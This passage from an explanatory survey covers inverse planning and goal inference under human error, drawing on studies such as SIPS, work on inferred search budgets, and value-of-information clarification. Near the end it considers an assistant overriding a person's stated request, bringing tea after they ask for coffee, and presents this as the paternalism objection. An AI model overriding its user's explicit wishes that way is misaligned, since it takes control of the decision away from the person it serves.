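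A player who plans the whole route would do this with probability 0.9 if they wanted the near prize, and with probability 0.05 if they wanted the far one. The 0.05 allows for random error. The probability that they want the far prize falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.05.

Now suppose the observer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the player is short-sighted. A short-sighted player who wants the far prize heads straight towards it and unlocks the near door with probability 0.6. One who wants the near prize still unlocks that door with probability 0.9. The likelihood for the far prize becomes 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.325, and its probability is 0.325 / (0.325 + 0.9), or about 0.27. The near prize is still the better guess, but an assistant now has good reason to ask before helping. The probability that the player is short-sighted also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.61.

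The gap between the two observers grows with repetition. Suppose the player goes through ten such mazes, with a new key each time and always after the same kind of prize, and unlocks the near door in six of them. That is the average for a short-sighted player who wants the far prize. The observer who assumes the player plans fully now gives the far prize a probability of about 0.0002, while the observer who allows for short-sightedness gives it about 0.92. The extra mazes have made the first observer more certain of the wrong answer. If the errors had been random, and as rare as that observer assumed, the correct choices would have outweighed them.

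Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this kind of damage with simulated people. They altered one part at a time of the equation that gives an action's total worth, to produce biases such as a shorter horizon or an inflated estimate of the chance of good outcomes. Because they had set each simulated person's rewards, they could check how much probability an observer ended up giving to the true ones. An observer who treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior.

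One of their examples is much like the maze with the key. A person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward because the larger one is farther away than that. An observer who assumes the person's mistakes are random concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one.

The observer's model of the bias does not have to be exact. Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed noise. So did an observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

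The Boltzmann rule also ignores how hard it is to work out what an action is worth, because it makes the chance of an action depend only on its true worth. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent in a maze that can walk to a blue star or an orange one. The agent goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue one when finding the orange star takes a harder search, even though the best route is no longer than before. The rule predicts the same choice in both mazes, so an observer who relies on it may conclude that the agent's tastes have changed.

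### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

An observer can avoid these problems by modelling how the person looks for a plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that does this, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

The simulated person plans with a modified version of A* search, a standard procedure that explores possible future states and usually takes the most promising first. It judges how promising a state is by f = c + h, where c is the cost of getting to the state and h is a rough estimate of the distance from there to the goal. The person examines only a limited number of states, called the search budget, then heads for the last one examined. The budget varies at random, with an average of 38 under the settings used in the main experiments. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected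 happens, the person searches again from wherever they are.

The search itself is also slightly random. The person picks state s to examine next with a probability that depends on its promise:

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

Here g is the goal and γ sets the amount of randomness. At γ = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, a state that looks one step better than another is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely to come next. Most errors therefore come from the small budget and the rough estimate of distance. In the maze with the key, an estimate that ignores locked doors makes the near door look like progress towards the far prize. If the budget runs out before the search reaches the second door, the person makes a plan that wastes the key.

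To infer a goal, the observer has to consider the plans that the person may have made along the way:

P(g | o) ∝ P(g) Σ ∏ₜ P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g) P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)

The new element is pₜ, the person's plan at step t. The first term after ∏ₜ gives the probability that the person keeps or extends the old plan in a particular way, and this is where the limited search comes in. The next term gives the action, which follows from the plan. The last two give the resulting state of the world and what the observer sees of it, o, which may contain errors. The sum Σ runs over every possible sequence of states, plans and actions. There are far too many to count, so SIPS estimates the result from a sample:

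1. Draw a set of hypotheses from the prior. Each consists of a goal and an empty plan, and all have the same weight.
2. When the person acts, move every hypothesis forward by one step. If its plan already covers that step, follow the plan. If not, run the limited search to extend it.
3. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the new observation, given the state that the hypothesis predicted.
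4. If a few hypotheses come to hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights. This drops the unlikely ones and copies the likely ones.
5. After such a redraw, try revising the hypotheses. A revision can swap in a goal close to where the person now is, or make a new plan from around the moment when the old one stopped matching the person's actions.
6. Add up the weights for each goal and divide by the total to get its probability.

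Revision can bring back a goal the observer dropped too early. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed it for badly flawed or failed plans, but left it out of their main accuracy tests because it is slow and hard to tune.

The method needs less computation because the observer plans only as far ahead as the person does. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning first works out the value of every state for every possible goal, which soon becomes impractical. The four test domains ranged in size from a taxi puzzle with 125 states to a network under attack, which had about 10³⁰ states. The other two were Doors, Keys & Gems, a maze game in which each key opens one door, and Block Words, in which the player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

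In one maze, a simulated player wants a blue gem that lies behind two locked doors. The player has one key, ignores two others at the bottom of the maze and unlocks the first door, after which the gem is permanently out of reach. SIPS identified the blue gem as the goal when the player turned towards that door, and its answer did not change after the failure. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with Boltzmann noise still rated a red gem most likely, though the player had walked past the red gem's door.

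An older method, plan recognition as planning, also failed here. For each goal, it compares the shortest plan that fits the person's actions so far with the shortest plan from the start, and treats a large detour as evidence against that goal. It assumes that the person can still reach every goal, so once the key was gone, it gave all three gems the same probability.

The table covers simulated players who planned imperfectly. It shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, with the average computing time per step in brackets.

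| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Plan recognition as planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% (2.3 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 100% (7.7 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 70% (0.9 s) | 33% (133 s) | 83% (3.1 s) |
| Block Words | 5 | 97% (4.4 s) | 53% (61 s) | 100% (39 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 80% (27 s) | 5% (1,040 s) | 100% (330 s) |

Plan recognition as planning was more accurate than SIPS in all four domains, but took three to twelve times as long per step. Most of these domains also do not allow the irreversible failures that SIPS handles best. Inverse reinforcement learning did no better than chance in two domains because it could not compute the values of so many states. When the researchers gave it the recorded paths in advance, it was about as accurate as SIPS, so its poor scores in the table are weak evidence about whether noise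 is a good model of error.

The simulated players also planned exactly as SIPS assumes, which made the task easier. As a check, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had five volunteers solve puzzles in two of the domains. With no information about how the volunteers planned, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words.

A few people (eight according to the paper's main text, five according to its supplement) also judged a player's goal in ten mazes. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann model. The two models differed most when a player turned back for a second key. The human judges and SIPS quickly changed their answer to the gem that needed two keys. The Boltzmann model kept its earlier guess for longer because it treats walking back as a random error.

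SIPS needs a list of possible goals in advance, and it treats each goal as final, although people often pursue one goal for the sake of another. It also needs a reasonable guess at how the person estimates their distance from a goal. In Block Words, some simulated players judged progress only by counting the parts of the goal they had left to complete. Their behaviour was so erratic that SIPS ranked the true goal first only 37% of the time, even when it correctly assumed that they estimated distance this way.

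Observers have limited computation too. In *Planning as Goal Recognition*, Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) describe an observer who knows only a sample of the routes an agent might take, and who treats any other route as not aimed at the goal. They use this idea to steer automated planners towards partial plans that look intended, and report improvements to some of the best planners. They did not study human mistakes. The rule would be risky with people, because a clumsy route is often one the observer never thought of.

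### Mistakes in goals, plans and actions

SIPS as first published allows for bad plans but not for slips or muddled goals. Alanqary and colleagues added both. At each step, their simulated person has a small chance of swapping the goal for a garbled version, such as the same letters in another order, and a similar chance of returning to the right one. The person also has a small chance of taking a random action instead of the planned one. The observer uses SIPS to infer the original goal from the actions.

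The researchers wanted to know whether people allow for the same mistakes when they watch others. They showed volunteers animated players in Doors, Keys & Gems and in Block Words, paused the animations at set points and asked which goal was most likely. Better guesses earned more money. They compared the average answers with those of the full model, the Boltzmann model and versions of the full model that each left out one type of mistake.

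In the maze game, the answers of 18 people had a correlation of 0.87 with the full model's. One player used a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem and could not open the second. Both people and the full model identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though people could see that the player would never get it. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of the red gem fell at that moment and that of a yellow gem rose, because the player could still reach only the yellow one.

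In Block Words, the correlation was 0.86, with 27 people. When a player stacked "paer", people concluded that the intended word was "pear" once all four letters were in place. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" more likely, because it takes fewer moves to make from "paer" than "pear" does.

The version of the model without planning limits did poorly when players planned badly in the maze, and the version without slips did poorly when they slipped. But simpler models matched people's judgements slightly better than the full model for slips in the maze, and the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well with short-sighted plans in Block Words. Alanqary and colleagues suspect this was because those plans took only one or two moves to undo, so they looked like slips.

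These correlations measure how closely the model's inferences match people's, not how often either is right. The researchers designed the animations to contain particular mistakes, and fitted the models to the same judgements used to compare them. The full model has more adjustable settings than the Boltzmann model, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it outperformed the Boltzmann model across most of the settings the researchers tried.

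Some volunteers also had to say whether the player had made a mistake. When the player had, 81% noticed in the maze and 70% in Block Words, but people correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. Observers can therefore infer a goal correctly without being able to say what went wrong.

### Learning how far someone thinks ahead

In these models the researchers decide how search budgets vary, and the same assumption applies to everyone. Jacob and colleagues estimate budgets from behaviour, along with the goals. They treat a person's choice as an average over possible amounts of thought:

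π(a | s) = Σ p(β | η) π(a | s; R, β)

Here β is the budget, the number of steps of thought the person gives to the decision, and the sum runs over all its possible values. The term p(β | η) is how often a person, or a group of similar people, uses that budget, and η stands for the settings to learn. The last term is the probability that someone with rewards R who stops thinking after β steps takes action a. The example with the key used the same kind of sum, over one long and one short budget, to combine 0.05 and 0.6 into 0.325.

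Many planning methods are "anytime" algorithms, which build each step on the last and give a usable answer whenever they stop. A computer that simulates 20 steps of a person's thought also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps along the way, so working out what the person would do after each number of steps up to 20 takes about as long as working it out for 20 alone.

Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents heading for one of five exits in a maze and looking 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered how many steps ahead each agent looked almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model fitted much the same noise level to all five agents and did not capture the differences between them.

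The researchers then used human data. In a colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener must identify it. The budget in this game is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. In the chess data, it is the number of positions a player considers before moving. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions of the next move in the maze and in chess, and of the intended colour in the colour game.

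| Task | Alternative model | Inferred budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze | 20 | 44 |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 43.77 | 44.17 |
| Chess, games grouped by time allowed | 43.61 | 44.15 |

The large gain in the maze comes from agents the researchers built to follow their own model. With real people, the gains are tiny, and in one case the alternative did better. The colour game leaves little room for improvement, since a model that takes every description literally already finds the colour 83.3% of the time. In chess, the alternative was a stronger method than Boltzmann noise, one that adjusts how far players trust their calculations over their first instinct. The chess test also involves no unknown goal, because everyone is trying to win.

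The inferred budgets make sense, which is some evidence that they measure something real. They were larger for stronger chess players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time. In the colour game, the weakest pairs of players seemed to take words literally, while better pairs sometimes reasoned about how their partner would understand them. A helper could use such an estimate. Jacob and colleagues suggest that someone who can see only a few steps ahead in a maze might need just one hint at the start.

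### When a bias reveals more than good planning

A biased person's behaviour can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational person's would, if the observer has a correct model of the bias. Chan and colleagues had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to read, but found that this is often false.

Their main example is a simulated driver who has to merge into a lane between two other cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges the same way whether or not they care much about speed, so an observer can't infer from the merge how much they want to go fast. A driver who doesn't plan that far ahead swings off the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot about speed, but merges normally if they care less, so an observer can infer the preference from the mistake.

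The observer knows how far ahead the driver plans, but starts out considering four possible sets of preferences equally likely, an uncertainty of 1.386 nats (ln 4). Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced this uncertainty by only 0.004 nats. The reduction was 0.562 nats for a driver who planned five steps ahead and 0.696 for one who planned three, about half of the total.

The general principle is that behaviour is informative only if it changes when the goal changes. Chan and colleagues express this as the mutual information between goals and behaviour:

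I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ))

θ stands for the person's rewards and d(θ) for the policy that their planner d produces from them. H(θ) is the observer's uncertainty about the rewards before seeing the policy, and H(θ | d(θ)) is what remains afterwards. If a rational planner produces the same policy for every θ, the two are equal and the observer learns nothing. Chan and colleagues proved that there are problems in which this happens while a Boltzmann planner's policy reveals the rewards completely.

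A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee picks tea every time, however slight the preference. Under the Boltzmann rule with α = 1, someone who values tea one unit more than coffee picks it about 73% of the time, and someone who values it three units more picks it about 95% of the time. An observer who sees enough choices can therefore tell a mild preference from a strong one by how often the person picks coffee.

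To see how common the effect is, Chan and colleagues generated 20 small random decision problems and tried each bias at many strengths. For every type of bias except one, which distorted how the person valued gains and losses, there was at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a rational person. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

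All the people in this study were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody can assign a bias to a real volunteer. Learning more from a biased person than from a rational one also requires a precise model of the bias. A rough model is only enough to do better than assuming the person's errors are random noise. The same short-sighted action can still badly mislead a real observer who is unsure how the person errs.

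### Proposing goals as programs

The methods so far choose from a short list of goals or estimate a few numbers, but household tasks do not come with such a list. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) use a vision-language model, an AI that takes in both images and text, to write the candidate goals. Each candidate is a short computer program that describes a task, such as putting all the utensils upright in a pot in order of size, in terms that also apply to new scenes.

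The system reconstructs the objects and their movements from one to three demonstrations. The vision-language model proposes several programs, and a robot planner scores each by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that program were the true intent. The model is then given the scores and details of what failed, and proposes improved programs. After a few rounds, the robot uses the program with the best score to plan its own movements in a new scene.

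The scoring still uses Boltzmann noise, but applies it separately to the choice of strategy and to how well the person carries it out. It can therefore account for someone who chooses a poor strategy but carries it out well, or the reverse. The planner also works out other strategies that would have achieved the same goal, because a detour suggests an extra aim only if a more direct route was available. If a person keeps a mug level all the way to a coaster, and few easy ways of moving it would have kept it level by chance, the system takes this as evidence that they meant to keep it upright.

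Zandonati and colleagues compared the system with a version in which the vision-language model relied on its own reasoning instead of the planner's scores. In simulated tasks about where objects should go, the full system succeeded in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three, compared with 19% and 22% for the other version. On tasks that also involved conditions or counting, the full system succeeded 24% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 14% for the other version.

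They then tested four longer tasks on a real robot arm. The system identified the correct intent in three of the four, whether it had seen one demonstration or three. The resulting plans succeeded in new scenes 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three, not counting physical failures such as dropped objects. Without the planner's scores, success after three demonstrations fell to 10%. Four tasks are too few for a reliable success rate, but the simulated tests showed the same pattern.

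The system can handle inefficient demonstrations but not failed ones. Before scoring a program, it checks whether the demonstration achieved the goal that the program describes, and rejects the program if it did not. Under that rule, an observer who saw the player waste the key on the near door would give the far prize a probability of zero, lower than the 0.05 from assuming a full planner.

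## Telling a mistake from a different goal

A single action often fits a mistake and a different goal equally well, as opening the left-hand cupboard did in the tea example. To tell them apart, the observer needs more evidence that is likelier under one explanation than the other. This might be what the person could see beforehand, how they react to the result, what they do after a correction or in an easier task, or what they say, though any of these can also suggest the wrong explanation.

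### What the person could see

Odd behaviour is more likely to come from a false belief if the person had no way of learning the truth. In the tea example, the observer put the chance that the person had the cupboards mixed up at 0.4. Suppose the observer finds out that the person was away when someone rearranged the kitchen, and raises that chance to 0.9. If the person opens the left-hand cupboard, the probability that they want tea is then 0.91 instead of 0.63. If the person had helped to move the tins, and the chance of a mix-up were 0.05, the same action would make that probability 0.28.

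People readily use this kind of evidence. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, reused a task from 2017 in which a student crosses a campus to choose a food truck and can see only some of the trucks along the way. Volunteers had watched the student's path and judged what the student believed and wanted. Ying and colleagues built a system in which an AI model turns the written instructions and pictures into a formal description of the scene, and inverse planning then infers the student's beliefs and desires. They measured how well the system's answers agreed with the volunteers' average judgements, not whether the answers were accurate. Over 78 scenes, the correlation was 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model of the time, reached 0.52 and 0.45 with the same material.

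The observer also has to know what rules the person thinks apply. In another test, volunteers watched a player walk past some nearby keys towards a more distant one. When each key opened only one door, they concluded that the player wanted gem B, because a player after any other gem would have taken a closer key. Other volunteers saw the same walk but had read that keys could be reused, and they rated gems A and B about equally likely. The researchers' system changed its answer in the same way. The AI models that answered without inverse planning, including o3, still rated gem B most likely.

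An observer can misread this evidence by assuming that the person noticed and remembered what was in view. Someone can look straight at a label without reading it, or forget by Tuesday what they saw on Monday. An observer who assumes they must have known will mistake absent-mindedness for a preference.

### A change of course

Suppose the person looks into the left-hand cupboard, sees the coffee, closes the door and opens the right-hand one. Whatever they believed before, they now know where both drinks are, so the second choice is much stronger evidence of their goal than the first. We again assume a 0.9 probability that they open the cupboard they intend to, so the probability of opening the right-hand one is 0.9 if they want tea and 0.1 if they want coffee. Multiplying by the earlier probability of each goal gives 0.63 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57 for tea and 0.37 × 0.1 ≈ 0.04 for coffee. After normalising,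 the probability of tea rises from 0.63 to about 0.94. If the person had taken the coffee instead, it would have fallen to about 0.16.

The person's choice of the second door also helps to explain their choice of the first. The probability that they had the cupboards mixed up at the start rises from 0.56 to 0.81, and most of the remaining probability is that they wanted tea, knew where it was and slipped. Even an observer who had never considered a mix-up would now raise the probability that the person wanted tea from 0.21 to 0.70.

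Turning back after a discovery suggests that the person had a false belief, but it can also mean that they have switched goals. If the coffee tin turns out to be empty, someone who came for coffee may well settle for tea. They would then open the right-hand cupboard about as often as someone who came for tea, so the probability that the person came for tea would stay at 0.63. The observer therefore has to know what the person discovered, not just that they turned back.

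Surprise shows that something did not match the person's expectations, so it is direct evidence about their beliefs and only indirect evidence about their goal. If a startled look made the observer certain that the person had expected tea in the left-hand cupboard, the two rows of the earlier table with correct beliefs would be ruled out, and the probability that the person wanted tea would be 0.252 / (0.252 + 0.012), or about 0.95. A real look is less conclusive. The person might be startled by the price on the tin, or might have expected tea in that cupboard but wanted coffee and opened it by mistake.

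When someone regrets what they did, bad planning or temptation is a more likely explanation than a different goal, because people seldom regret getting what they wanted. But people do regret good decisions that turned out badly, and some express regret because others expect it. A calm face is also weak evidence that someone did what they intended. In Meltzoff's experiment, the adult gave no sign of failure, and the children still produced the acts he had attempted.

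### Correcting the person or easing the task

A misconception changes what a person does, so the most direct test is to correct it and see whether the behaviour changes. If the observer mentions that the tea is now on the right, someone who wants tea but has mixed up the cupboards will change direction, while someone who wants coffee will carry on.

The test can fail in both directions. Someone who wants tea will carry on if they doubt the information or did not hear it. Someone who came for coffee may switch to tea because the remark made them want some, or because they took it as an offer they should politely accept. The remark has then changed the goal it was meant to reveal. A correction also does not help people who already have the facts, such as the man who locked himself out because he did not think ahead.

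An observer who suspects that limited computation caused a mistake can test this with an easier version of the same task. The player in the maze with the single key unlocked the near door, which left a probability of 0.27 that they wanted the far prize. Suppose the observer then gives them a maze with no second door, where even a short-sighted player can find the way to the far prize. A player who wants the far prize goes there with probability 0.9, and one who wants the near prize does so with probability 0.1. If the player goes to the far prize, the probability that they want it rises to about 0.77, and their choice of the near door in the harder maze looks like a failure of planning.

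However, making a task easier to plan can also reduce the effort of carrying it out. A player may have seen the whole route to the far prize in the first maze and decided that it was not worth the effort. A different choice in the second maze would then show that effort matters to them, not that they had planned badly. The test works best when the change reduces how far ahead the person has to think but keeps the route the same length. It also does not detect any misconception that the person holds in both versions.

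### Temptation and the two donut shops

Some people know the facts and can plan, but still act against their own intentions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) studies this case together with false beliefs. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets smoking and wishes to quit. A model that assumes people prefer what they choose most often predicts this person's behaviour well but gets their values wrong.

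The scenarios take place on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into the second donut store, which is on the way. Her path makes little sense for either goal, because the café is further on and the first donut store is closer to where she started. Beth starts from the same place and reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second store.

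The explanation Evans and colleagues offer is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A person who discounts in this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Such a person is time-inconsistent: they make plans that they later abandon. In the model, the expected worth of an action is

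EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

U(s, a) is the utility of action a in state s, d is the number of steps until that action, and k sets how steeply the person discounts. E is the average over what may happen next. The person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using EU as the value of each action.

The term a′ is the person's prediction of what they will do next. A "naive" agent, like Alice, assumes their later self will weigh the options as they do now, from a distance. A "sophisticated" agent, like Beth, knows their later self will weigh each option as it looks from close by.

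An example with invented numbers shows how Alice can set out for the café but end up in the donut store. Suppose a donut gives her 10 units of pleasure on arrival and 6 units of displeasure one step later, while the café gives her 8 units of pleasure. She discounts with k = 1, and the café is two steps beyond the donut store. Six steps before the store, the donut is worth 10/7 − 6/8 ≈ 0.68 to her and the café 8/9 ≈ 0.89, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the store, the donut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café 8/3 ≈ 2.7, so she goes in. Without discounting, the café is worth twice as much as the donut.

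The observer starts with a range of possible agents, who differ in their utilities, their beliefs about which shops are open, their discount rate, how randomly they act, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or do not discount at all. It then uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each combination. From Alice's walk, the observer infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, since she set out for it, but not strongly enough to walk past the donut store. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's walk is that she wanted noodles, didn't know the shop was closed, and settled for the café when she got there.

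The model can also infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. From three walks, two ending at a donut store and one at the café, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people each judged either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two trips that suggested she liked the café. Of four explanations, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

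In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, in their own words and without knowing the walker's past choices or beliefs. The researchers sorted the explanations into four types that matched settings in the model, and few fell outside them. For both walks, the three most common explanations were also the three that ranked highest in the model. People now explained the walks by false belief or simple preference more often than by temptation. For instance, some people thought that the walker did not know about the closer donut store. Temptation also ranks lower in the model, because it explains these paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

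In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. Because 54% is also close to an even split, the result mainly shows that people do not simply count choices.

The first two experiments suggest that an observer's conclusion depends heavily on background evidence. People who knew the walker's habits and knowledge attributed the detour to temptation, while people who knew neither thought first of ignorance or taste. The comparison is imperfect because one group rated ready-made explanations and the other wrote their own. All three experiments use human judgement as the standard, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such methods.

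### Combining instructions with actions

What a person says is often the easiest evidence to get about their goal. But speech is usually incomplete, because people leave out whatever they expect the listener to work out from context. Someone who asks a friend to hold "that door" relies on the friend to see which door they are walking towards.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated assistant that infers a person's goal from both actions and words. The assistant assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part, and sometimes says a short piece of the rest aloud. For each possible goal, it calculates how likely the person's actions and words would be, using a language model for the words, and multiplies both likelihoods by the goal's prior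 probability. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible.

In one problem, a player asks for a red key, but the gem they seem to want is behind two red doors, so the assistant fetches two keys rather than one. In another, someone sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives" without saying how many, and the assistant brings three of each.

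The researchers tested the method on 30 maze problems with four possible gems and 25 problems in a simulated household. A hundred volunteers also judged the maze problems. The table shows the average probability each method gave to the true goal, and what share of the help it chose was right.

| Evidence used | Maze, true goal | Maze, right help | Household, true goal | Household, right help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
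| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Human volunteers | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |

In the maze, inferring the goal from actions alone worked little better than guessing at random among the four gems, which would score 0.25. But adding the actions to the words raised the probability assigned to the true goal from 0.55 to 0.74. Perfect scores were impossible because the goal was ambiguous in some problems.

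GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images, scored 0.29 in the maze, but that result is out of date. When Ying and colleagues ran an extended version of the task in 2025, o3's answers correlated with human judgements at 0.81, about the same as their own system's 0.78.

An assistant that infers a person's goal from a shared task can be misled by its own behaviour. If it has done nothing so far and treats its inaction as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person wants something they need no help with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore count only the person's actions as evidence.

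Their speakers always know where everything is, so their words and actions are nearly independent clues. But a misconception can distort both at once. The man who salted his coffee might have asked a colleague to pass "that jar", and an observer who treated the request as separate evidence would have become more certain that he wanted salt. The method also goes through every possible goal, which no assistant could do with the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

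### When to act and when to ask

An assistant with a best guess can act on it or ask the person. Suppose that right help has a value of 1, wrong help has a value of −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the time and attention it takes. If the guess is right with probability p, acting has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the person always answers correctly, asking has a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking is therefore better when p is below 0.95.

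After the person opens the left-hand cupboard, the probability of tea is 0.63 and acting is worth about 0.26, so asking is clearly better for the assistant. When the person moves on to the right-hand cupboard, the probability rises to 0.94 and the value of acting to about 0.88, so asking is only slightly better.

The threshold depends on what happens after a wrong guess. If wrong help has a value of −10 instead of −1, as when an assistant deletes a file that nobody can recover, acting is better only when p is above 0.99. If the person can correct the error with a remark that lowers the value by 0.2, and then gets the right help, acting is worth 1 − 0.2(1 − p). This is better than asking when p is above 0.5, so at 0.63 the assistant should bring the tea.

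People do not always describe their goals correctly, though. They may answer in a hurry, say what sounds sensible, or not know what they want until they see it. Suppose a person names their true goal with probability r, whichever goal that is. If the assistant follows the answer, asking is worth 2r − 1 − 0.1, which is more than 2p − 1 only if p is below r − 0.05. If r is 0.9, asking is worthwhile only while p is below 0.85. When p is 0.94, asking would not help, because tea would still be the more likely goal, with a probability of 0.63, even after the person had answered "coffee".

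A question's usefulness also depends on its wording. "Shall I get it from the left-hand cupboard?" is useless here, because a tea drinker who has mixed up the cupboards and a coffee drinker who hasn't will both say yes. "Tea or coffee?" asks which drink the person wants, so a false belief about the cupboards doesn't affect the answer.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into a language-model assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The model proposes several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. For a possible question, it simulates how a user with each intent would answer, updates its ratings, and estimates how good its best action would then be. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. If the user can correct a wrong action afterwards,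 it simulates those corrections too.

In tests on cooking tasks, simulated users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When the assistant could draw on examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, about six percentage points more than a policy of always asking. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as the assistant. Without the examples, the assistant satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as always asking, but asked an eleventh as many questions.

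In a second test, on ambiguous factual queries, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared a version in which the assistant's answer ended the conversation with one in which the user could object. Only their method needed less clarification in total when the user could object, because it relied partly on the user's corrections. Ordinary reasoning models did not make this adjustment. They asked for clarification less often when set to think harder, apparently because they spent the extra effort polishing an answer to their first interpretation.

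All these users were simulated. The method also looks only one question ahead, but *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that some questions are useful because of the next question they make possible. For example, asking "Hot or cold?" may not settle which drink to bring, but it determines what to ask next.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) provides some evidence from real users. Participants rated an assistant's understanding of what they wanted at 5.4 out of 7 when it asked clarifying questions and 4.9 when it did not. Satisfaction rose from 4.9 to 5.3, while trust did not change reliably. Few participants found the questions a burden. These ratings measure whether people felt understood, which they can feel even when the assistant has misread them.

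Developers and evaluators disagree about whether an assistant should, by default, attempt an unclear request or ask about it first. OpenAI's published rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, tell the assistant to weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be and how hard it would be to reverse. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear, the assistant should usually make an attempt and say what further information would help. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support their users' control over decisions, gives credit for asking when crucial information is missing, even when the assistant could have guessed. In terms of the calculation above, OpenAI's rule gives more weight to the user's time.

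### Who decides that it was a mistake

If an assistant is 94% sure that someone wants tea, and thinks people misreport their wishes one time in ten, the arithmetic for unreliable answers implies that it should bring tea even after the person asks for coffee. This illustrates the paternalism objection, which is that an observer who may call an action a mistake can override the person in the name of what they "really" want. The observer can then treat any resistance as a further mistake, so no behaviour can prove the observer wrong.

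An assistant that recognises a mistake still has to choose how to respond. It can start by correcting the false belief, which leaves the decision to the person. Saying "The tea has moved to the right" helps the tea drinker and does not hinder the coffee drinker. The household robot of Kolb and colleagues also informs first. It identifies the objects whose positions the person seems to have wrong, then tells the person about the ones that matter for the current activity. For limited memory, *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that infers how quickly someone forgets and reminds them of what they saw earlier. Only the person's own actions change anything in its simulated world.

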